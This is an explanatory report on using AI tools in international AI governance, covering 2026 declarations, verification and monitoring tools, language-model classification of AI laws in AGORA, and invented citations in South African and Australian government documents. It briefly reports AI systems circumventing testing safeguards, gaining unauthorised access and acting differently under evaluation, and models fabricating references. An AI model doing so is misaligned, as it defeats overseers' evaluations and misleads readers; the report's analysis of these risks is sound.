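# Using AI tools to design and monitor international AI governance, and the risks of relying on them

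## International AI governance and the tasks AI tools could take on

International AI governance is the set of agreements, institutions and working practices through which governments try to manage the cross-border effects of artificial intelligence. It is young and mostly voluntary. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build and people in nearly every country use. Governments and international bodies could also use AI to compare laws, look for compromises, track incidents or check that a party is keeping its commitments. Here, "AI tool" means a machine-learning system that a governance body uses for such tasks, not the AI systems it is trying to govern, although the same company may well make both.

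### Governance in late 2026

During the high-level week of the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). So far, governments have mostly agreed on declarations, which are statements of intent that no court enforces. At a Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

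The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, and this time companies signed alongside governments. An early list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open for signature, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accountability for every actor according to its role, and to sharing information about serious incidents. The wording gives developers considerable discretion, since they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety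 group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Finland and Norway want something more permanent. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared incident reporting. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China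 had not, as The Hague Insider noted in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026). The institution does not exist yet, and the signatories ask states only to explore creating it, leaving its powers open.

At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish–Norwegian call (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).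 Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

Binding law is more limited. The Council of Europe opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what a developer may train. The European Union's AI Act is far more detailed but covers only one region. The European Commission began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, and the success of enforcement will depend partly on whether member states give their national authorities enough resources, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump brought together executives to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels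 Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Scientific panels and safety institutes supply expertise. Guterres described the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the Security Council as a way to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a way to give every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Safety institutes are government bodies that study and test models. Australia announced its own in December 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years. It is advisory and not backed by AI-specific regulation, according to *AI needs trust*, an article from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute.

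The literature review *International AI Institutions* groups forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. These bodies would build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research or distribute benefits. As of late 2026, governments have forums for discussion and advisers, but no worldwide body that can enforce limits on frontier AI or even verify that they are being followed.

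### Where the idea of using AI came from

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argued in *High-Tech International Law* (2020) that states could use computational tools for their international legal work, including preparing for treaty negotiations. She was writing about international law in general, before language models (AI systems trained on text that can read, classify, summarise and write) could draft a usable clause.

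In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that AI could help govern AI. He first notes that companies already use AI for safety and security. OpenAI's staff, for instance, used ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise messages from disinformation accounts. He adds that running a model costs much less than training it, so many copies of older models could examine each new one. Finally, he says AI could improve human decisions by advising officials, simulating unfamiliar situations or mediating between parties.

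Brundage claims only that the help will be "more than zero". The advantage from running many copies depends on people devoting a sizeable share of the world's compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they do) to it, and compute is also in demand for many other uses. He calls the decision-making uses quite speculative. He also notes that better vaccine design does not stop an outbreak if nobody can distribute the vaccine in time. Similarly, a better draft treaty is useless if the governments that matter will not sign it.

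The most systematic list is in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. It addresses existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects, and one group of its proposed applications would help rival parties coordinate. That group contains automated negotiation, automated verification or enforcement of treaties, and "structured transparency", monitoring that reveals a dangerous activity without exposing everything else people do.

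Forethought argues for building these tools early because, when AI improves quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant for. Markets will eventually supply most valuable applications, but they may be slow to supply those with no obvious customer, presumably including treaty verification. People can also speed up a useful tool on their own, whereas delaying a harmful one may require wide agreement. These are reasons to invest in the tools, but trials are needed to show whether they work.

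### Six tasks and the tools proposed for them

**Gathering evidence.** Officials need to know what the risks are and which rules already exist, so they spend much of their time reading laws, standards and test reports in many languages. Language models could classify and compare these texts. Forethought also proposes AI systems for fact-checking and forecasting. But faster reading does not give officials access to data that companies keep private. *International AI Institutions* cites Bak-Coleman and others, who argue that a scientific panel on digital technology would have a harder job than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because researchers often cannot get the data. Another critic, Roberts, observes that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the climate panel. AI has had no comparable assessments, and scientists agree less about some of its risks.

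**Drafting.** A first draft is quick to write, but it takes much longer to reach a text that every party has approved and reads in the same way. For example, the version of the Paris Call published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for urgent results. The versions from Government.nl and from the French presidency, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification". A language model could find such a difference across hundreds of pages in seconds and suggest wording to remove it, but governments should decide whether to promise results on verification.

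**Negotiating.** Forethought observes that talks often miss the best available deal when time is short, when there are many parties, or when the parties cannot speak openly about what they would accept. Software could search many possible agreements and estimate how different coalitions would react to each. An AI mediator would also hear from several parties, perhaps in confidence, and propose terms they might all accept. Some deadlocks have other causes. According to the Lowy Institute, talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty stalled because the consensus rule let a single state block the text, and Australia got round this in 1996 by taking the draft directly to the UN General Assembly. Since the delegates already had a text, a better proposal would probably not have helped them.

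**Monitoring** means continually collecting information about what states or companies are doing. It is laborious because there are many events, and the reports of them are scattered and inconsistent. Guterres asked in Bridgetown for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and the signatories of the Paris Call want to align how they classify incidents. Most of the proposed tools are language models that read news and official reports, pick out the relevant events and sort them into agreed categories.

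**Verification** is the narrower task of checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping a particular commitment. The Lowy Institute treats this as the major obstacle to any agreement to slow frontier development. Its example is a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a new model. A state that cannot check whether its rivals respect the cap has reason to assume they are cheating and to cheat as well. Inspectors could check, but they would need access to places and data that companies and armed forces guard closely, and arranging that access is slow. AI tools could look for signs of forbidden training from outside, for example in a data centre's electricity use. An AI inspector could work inside, examining confidential data and reporting only the answer to an agreed question. Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust systems might enforce some provisions themselves.

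**Revising rules** may be the task on which governments fall furthest behind. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's latest amendment of the AI Act, is typical of the pace. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, begins on 19 November 2025 and records adoption on 29 June 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, and one of its main results was to delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside safety-regulated products until August 2028, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). Forethought imagines a knowledge base in which software traces the consequences of each new finding and highlights where a strategy needs rethinking. A regulator could use the same method to find out which of its rules had gone out of date. That would shorten the time before someone proposes a change,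 but most of the eight months in the European case came after the proposal, while the institutions deliberated.

### Forethought's own warnings

Coordination tools benefit whoever has them, and Forethought warns that some could allow small cliques to gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. In international politics, the clique might be a few states with frontier AI companies. These states could use better negotiating and enforcement tools to settle terms among themselves and then present them to other states.

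The danger exists inside governments too. One reader of *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a forum post in favour of AI-assisted government, objected that leaders today need thousands of officials to inform them and carry out their policies. Those officials are a check on the leader because they can object or stall, and a leader with automated staff would not face that check. The post's author replied that the proposal was to augment institutions, not dismantle them, and that large bureaucracies often behave worse than small ones. Large bureaucracies may be less efficient, but the reply does not address the loss of officials who could refuse a bad order.

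Forethought also warns about tools that make commitments unbreakable. Such tools would make threats as binding as promises, which could set off a race to extort opponents. They could also lock in a choice before people know enough to choose well. European lawmakers, for example, decided that their original timetable was wrong and delayed it. They could not have done so if software had enforced the original dates with no provision for amendment.

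### Misses, false alarms and automation bias

A monitoring or verification tool can fail to report a real event (a miss) or report an event that did not happen (a false alarm). Designers can usually reduce misses by making the tool more sensitive, but this increases false alarms. Making it less sensitive has the opposite effect.

When violations are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres and one is breaking it. The detector has a 90% chance of catching the violator and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it will raise about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Each alarm could lead to an accusation against a state. Missed violations are also harmful, because the other parties keep complying with an agreement that someone has already broken.

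The usual remedy is to have a person check the output, but this works less well than one would hope because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* raises a similar concern that people may treat the presence of AI as a guarantee and become less vigilant, in which case a flawed tool could leave them worse off than having none. The author expects the benefits to outweigh this risk but concedes that the question is empirical.

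### Three kinds of reliance

Governments can rely on AI in three distinct ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The most familiar kind of reliance is on a tool's accuracy. A ministry that uses a language model to summarise foreign laws depends on the summaries being right. The ministry can measure the tool's accuracy by testing it on documents its lawyers already know, and can avoid using it for tasks where the error rate is too high or where nobody can establish the right answer.

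Even an accurate AI tool, if controlled by a supplier, can become unavailable, change without notice or expose a government's questions to the company that runs it. Countries that cannot build cutting-edge models will have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to a note co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and quoted in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement in 2026 that addresses overreliance on a few providers of critical digital services, as Nordic Defence Sector reported in *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In AI governance, the supplier may also be the company under regulation. The Lowy Institute argues that a country with frontier laboratories makes a less trusted verifier, since it could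 go easy on its own companies or use inspections to spy on their rivals. A verification tool built by one of those laboratories would raise the same suspicion.

Reliance on the regulated system's own good behaviour is the least obvious of the three. A body that judges a model by its test answers assumes that the model will act the same way in use. The leaders who signed the Finnish–Norwegian call had reason to doubt this, because they wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Scoring the answers more accurately or buying the scoring tool from someone else does not remove the problem. The body needs some evidence that the model cannot influence, such as records of which chips ran and how much electricity they drew.

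## Language models that sort the world's AI rules

Negotiators can look up existing AI rules in AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive), a public collection run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It contains more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards, according to CSET. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to sort these documents by risk, industry and several other features. Using the map to find a law requires little trust in the model, because users can read the law themselves, but using it to find out what the law leaves out requires much more.

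### How a document enters the archive

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how human screeners collect documents from official sources such as Congress.gov, unofficial trackers such as the OECD's, and lists compiled by other researchers. A single screener decides whether each document belongs in the archive. The document has to address the development, deployment or use of AI "directly and substantively", so a bill that mentions AI only in its introductory findings is excluded. A law on self-driving cars can be included even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Older laws of general application, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, are excluded, although a regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI would be included.

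AGORA's screeners also divide up large laws. Most of the defence authorisation act that the US Congress passes each year has nothing to do with AI, so they enter the AI-related sections as separate documents. One act can therefore count many times in a tally.

An annotator then reads each document in full, writes a summary and decides which of 77 labels apply. The labels describe risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and fields of application. A second annotator reviews the document, and the two discuss any disagreements. To test consistency, Arnold and colleagues gave the same 21 documents to two pairs of annotators and measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The overall score was 0.83, but scores for individual labels ranged from 0.43 to 1, so even trained people with a written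 codebook can disagree quite often about some of these concepts.

This work is slow. When AGORA launched in July 2024, it had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. Another 278 were still being annotated. Arnold and colleagues already planned to experiment with language models to speed up the work.

### What the model does with each document

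The MIT team's categories are separate from AGORA's 77 labels. The model scores every document against 24 AI risks and 14 economic sectors. It also checks each document for six stages in the life of an AI system, from planning to monitoring, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages*. Another check covers ten technical terms that define which systems a document is about, according to the technical-scope page of the initiative's *AI Governance Map*. The April 2026 update also covers legislative status and the actors concerned, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

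The model scores risks and sectors from 1 to 3. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scoring guide. For a risk, a 1 means the document never mentions it. A 2 means a brief mention, at most a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3 means the document sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

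Under the guide, a document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning that rules or oversight are inadequate or fall behind the technology. A law that creates an oversight board does not cover this risk unless it explains how the board might fail, a distinction the model tended to miss. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* listed governance failure among the most covered risks but warned readers not to use that result, because the model did not interpret the category accurately enough. The current notes in the initiative's *Risk Subdomain* still report that the model finds too much coverage when a document contains governance-related language.

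The team has changed its method in response to such problems. It replaced a five-point scoring scale with a three-point one because the results were more reliable, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the April 2026 report. The team also rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident. Two weaknesses remain, according to the same summary. The model confuses neighbouring stages, such as deployment and monitoring, and it classifies sectors accurately only when the document names them.

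### Five models, six reviewers and six documents

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) first tested the approach in a pilot for *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. CSET reports that they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 others. Hung and colleagues add that the six documents came from several US jurisdictions, and that the team looked at cost, how consistent the different approaches were, and whether people and models generally agreed. Claude performed best. Neither account gives the agreement scores, so readers can't tell how often Claude was wrong.

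Six documents would have been too few to settle that anyway. If a model makes a certain mistake in one document out of ten, six documents picked at random would contain no instance of it 53% of the time. Even if Claude had made no mistakes on the six, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of documents with mistakes would still be 39%, or nearly 400 out of 1,000. The reviewers had more than six judgements to compare, because each document produces many scores, 24 for risks alone. But scores from the same document are not independent, since a model that misreads a bill's purpose will probably get several of them wrong. The best of five models also tends to do a little better on the documents used to choose it than on others, because luck helps decide which model comes first.

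Rare risks are the hardest to check. By the model's own scores, multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in only nine of the 684 US federal documents that Hung and colleagues analysed. A random sample of six documents would have a 92% chance of including none of those nine. The pilot's six documents may not have been chosen at random, and the team could have picked some with unusual risks, but six documents could cover only a few such risks.

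Simple percentages are misleading here too. A model that never reported multi-agent risks would match the recorded answers on 675 of the 684 documents, which is 98.7%, and it would be useless. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The useless model would have a kappa of 0, and a perfect one would have a kappa of 1.

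*Unmitigated?* (2026) reports kappa scores for a similar task, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 applied the same list of 24 risks to company documents. The model first decided whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, and human reviewers independently coded a random sample of passages. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual reviewers, but only from 0.43 to 0.72 between two reviewers. On this question, then, the model was roughly as good as another human reviewer, and possibly better. However, the question was fairly easy, passages from company documents are shorter than whole laws, and a different model sorted AGORA.

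*Unmitigated?* also required GPT-5.2 to give a confidence rating and a quotation from the passage for every risk it reported. A person then reviewed its classifications against the quotations and the original documents. This method is worth copying because it makes false alarms easy to spot, though it helps less with missed risks, which have no quotation to check.

To find misses, people have to read documents that the model marked as empty. The federal set has 675 such documents for multi-agent risks. If reviewers read 100 of them at random and found no misses, as many as 18 could still plausibly remain, twice the number of documents that the model found. The MIT team currently corrects the tool through spot-checks, and a systematic validation study is under way, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

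An international secretariat could use the same procedure to sort its own mandates or the replies to a consultation, and it would have even more reason to check for what the model missed. If the model missed a mandate, a task that member states had agreed on might go undone, and if it missed part of a reply, the people drafting the text might never see a government's objection. The secretariat would also need to test the model separately in each language it works in, since good results in English would not guarantee good results in Arabic or Chinese.

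### Which risks the documents cover

In the 2026 map, the largest number of documents cover security flaws in AI systems, followed by governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds the least coverage for the welfare and rights of AI systems, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm. Hung and colleagues give exact counts for the 684 US federal documents, proposed or enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These are some of them:

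| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that set out measures in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
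| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe measures to address it in detail. Nearly half of the federal documents mention security flaws, for example, but only about one in nine sets out what to do about them.

The broad pattern is believable. Privacy and security were regulated before modern AI, so lawmakers had templates, whereas nobody has much experience writing rules for interacting AI agents. The exact order at the top is less certain. Governance failure ranked first and security second in the pilot, but they swapped places in the update. The archive had grown only slightly by then, so the new scale and instructions may well explain much of the change. The model is known to find too much coverage, so the figure of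 267 for governance failure is probably too high. This bias affects the low counts less, but they could still be wrong if the model misses rare risks. Hung and colleagues have not published a miss rate, and they call for more extensive validation.

### When a gap in the archive is not a gap in the law

The archive is mostly in English, and about two-thirds of it consists of the federal documents in that table. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns users not to treat it as representative of the world. A negotiator who did would get a skewed picture of how governments regulate AI.

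The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires most developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Suppose the negotiator is drafting a clause on AI's energy use and doesn't know this. She sees that 38 of 684 documents mention environmental harm and that two describe measures in detail, concludes that governments have left the subject alone, and proposes a duty to report energy use as a new idea. She has wasted some time, and she may also have drafted a definition that conflicts with one already in force across 27 countries.

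She could also go wrong about the United States. Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. The median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. Of the documents that cover fraud and scams, only a fifth mention finance. The mismatch may not reflect a gap in regulation, because general laws heavily regulate American finance and AGORA leaves those laws out by design. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat the mismatch as a reason to investigate, since general rules may not deal with everything AI does in a bank. The model also has trouble recognising a sector that a document does not name, which may contribute to the mismatch. Some national security documents may be missing from the data because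 they are secret.

She could also read too much into high counts. The tally gives a major executive order the same weight as a minor section of a spending bill, and it includes proposals that never became law. Of the documents in the archive that the model classed as binding law, only 44% were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals, according to learnbydoingwithsteven. Splitting defence acts into sections probably also helps explain why 415 of the 684 federal documents mention national security.

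AGORA is much safer as a source of precedents, one of the uses Arnold and colleagues had in mind. A negotiator looking for existing wording on, say, audits of hiring software can filter the archive, open ten documents and discard the three that are irrelevant. Each irrelevant document wastes a few minutes of her time. Before she tells other delegations that no rule exists, she should ask lawyers from the main legal systems about general law as well as AI law.

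### What officials and researchers want from such maps

Language models are only one way to map AI governance, and the people who would use such a map want more than a count of topics. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) summarise an April 2026 discussion of such maps in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, published that July. They work mainly at two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels.

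Participants were responding to a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, which proposes three tools. A "stack" sorts documents by how abstract they are, and grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. A "map" sorts them by theme, such as safety or transparency. "Anchors and hooks" traces how documents build on each other. For instance, the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process anchors other documents on risk management and hooks into the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. The MIT model's scores could help with the first two tools but would be little use for the third, because scoring documents separately does not show which ones depend on others.

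The most frequent request was to keep the stack and map continuously updated, since the landscape can change within a week. This is a good reason to use language models, which can classify a new law on the day it appears. But if the team changes the model or its instructions at the same time, users will not know whether the results changed because the law did or only because the classification method did, as may have happened with governance failure.

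Participants also wanted maps that show a company where complying with one framework largely satisfies another, for example where a national framework matches an international standard. These maps could save a lot of duplicated work, especially for small organisations. But mistakes would be more expensive than in a research archive, because a company that wrongly believed it had met a legal duty could be fined. A lawyer would therefore have to confirm each match.

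The participants thought that most of the divergence between countries comes from language and infrastructure more than from different goals. If so, software that lines up definitions could remove much of it. One participant cautioned that technical systems may need to be interoperable, meaning that they can exchange and use the same information, but laws need only be compatible, so that different rules can exist side by side. A tool that reported every difference between two laws as a defect could make a deliberate political choice look like a drafting error.

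Some organisations have begun to use AI systems to carry out governance as well as to study it, and participants thought this needed scrutiny. For the mapping itself, they suggested starting from existing resources such as the OECD's Policy Navigator, which covers policies from more than 80 countries. One proposed next step was to combine it with the OECD's other databases and arrange the result according to the stack. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants pointed to an existing OECD expert group in connection with that work.

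## Invented references in official policy documents

A reference invented by a language model is harder to spot than a law the model has filed under the wrong heading. Users can open the law and see the mistake, but an invented reference looks real until someone tries to find the source. Since 2025, such references have appeared in official documents in Australia and South Africa, including South Africa's draft national policy on AI.

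### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft AI policy for public comment in March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft proposed an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Journalists looked up its 67 references and found that at least six did not exist, according to News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026).

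One of the six references cited the *AI Policy Journal*, but the journalists found no trace of a journal by that name. Four others cited real journals. Editors at two of these confirmed that they had never published the articles, and the editor of a third could not find the article attributed to his journal. News24 could not determine whether every entry was real, so there may be more than six invented references.

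The organisation Article One also wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. His department at first told News24 that the problems were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance. On 26 April Malatsi withdrew the whole draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue". The withdrawal became formal on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

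The department had been working on the policy since 2024. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee in May that two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the text. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that they had not disclosed this during drafting. Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish and used as background, but she did not confirm that the false ones came from it.

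The Chilean explanation is doubtful. Four of the five invented titles that News24 printed mention South Africa, and the fifth mentions Africa. A Chilean document would have had little reason to cite them. A model more likely made them up, or adapted them from something else, while officials were working on the South African text.

Several people could have caught the problem before publication. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi said he had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. He also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*). Both statements can be true, because reviewers tend to argue about the policy and assume that whoever wrote the reference list has checked it, and Cabinet ministers have even less reason to look.

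The department appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the draft and its evidence. It first planned to publish a new version for comment in January 2027, but the public will not see one before March, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). The consultation will therefore restart almost a year late at best.

Other South African institutions made the same mistake. TechCentral (2026) reported that the Department of Home Affairs suspended two officials over invented references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration, which Cabinet had also approved. In August 2026, a labour commissioner relied partly on a court judgment that did not exist when he let six former postal workers pursue a dismissal claim. Broughton (2026) reported in *South Africa* that the judge who reviewed the ruling said the commissioner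 appeared to have relied on AI without checking it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code.

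The false references came from a different use of AI. Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance that, after finishing the review, its team used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. The team gave the tools its full source list along with the draft citations. Completing a citation means supplying any missing details, and a language model may invent those details.

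The July 2025 report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. According to a journalist's enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, Crawford confirmed that neither book existed. She had written a different book and some blog posts with similar titles. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it in support of modular software design. According to the same enquiry, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the summary of the court case contained a made-up quotation from the judgment.

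Deloitte has given two different accounts of its review. In September 2025 it told the Department of Finance that the whole team had received training in responsible AI use, and that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some but not all of the errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) conceded in a letter of apology from its chief executive that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department published the report without noticing the errors. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed them and alerted the media. The Department of Finance learned of them from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

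The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had never told it AI had caused the errors, and demanded repayment of the last instalment of the fee. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. The firm's chief risk officer oversaw a full review, and the department published a corrected version in October. Deloitte's list of changes includes a new note on the approved use of AI to analyse code, but no such note on the citation work that caused the errors. The department posted another corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), so the full review probably missed something.

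Deloitte maintained that its findings had not changed. This may well be right, since much of the work involved examining software. But readers who can't inspect the code have to rely on Deloitte's account, and the false references made that account less credible.

### Why language models invent references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. References follow a strict pattern of surname, year, title, journal, volume and pages, so a model can assemble a convincing one from plausible parts. One of the invented South African references listed "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa" as an article in volume 67, issue 1 of the *Journal of African Law*. The journal is real, but that issue contains no such article.

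AI models can decline to answer, but their training often discourages it. The philosopher Anné Verhoef's statement to News24 that AI applications "are programmed to always provide an answer" is therefore a little too strong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so developers who select for high scores favour models that guess.

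Kalai and colleagues suggest penalising wrong answers. If a test deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, a model with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and the model with a 10% chance would expect to lose 2.6 points by guessing. Their analysis also implies that models will make the most mistakes on facts that appear only once or so in the training data. The details of an obscure journal article are presumably facts of this kind.

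One study's results fit this explanation. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the models behind Deloitte's MyAssist, write six literature reviews on mental health. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* reports that 35 of the 176 references, or 20%, did not exist, and that 45% of the real ones contained errors. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references for depression, which researchers have studied heavily, but 28% and 29% for two less-studied disorders. AI regulation in South Africa also has a small literature, so a model would probably invent more references there than on a popular subject.

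Access to a search engine should help, since the model can look sources up, but its references can still be wrong. *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) tested eight AI search tools by giving them extracts from news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, and some often gave addresses that led nowhere. The task differed from writing a literature review, so we can't tell how much search reduces invention by comparing the two studies. Both studies also tested models that are now well behind the best. Newer models probably invent fewer references, but the South African cases show that officials were still publishing invented references in 2026.

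### Do people catch the mistakes?

Malatsi concluded that "vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical. Experiments suggest that vigilance is hard to maintain, even for trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who saw only correct recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

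The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. Still, the doctors were free to reject the errors, and their training had covered the risk. Deloitte's staff had also been taught the importance of checking outputs against source materials.

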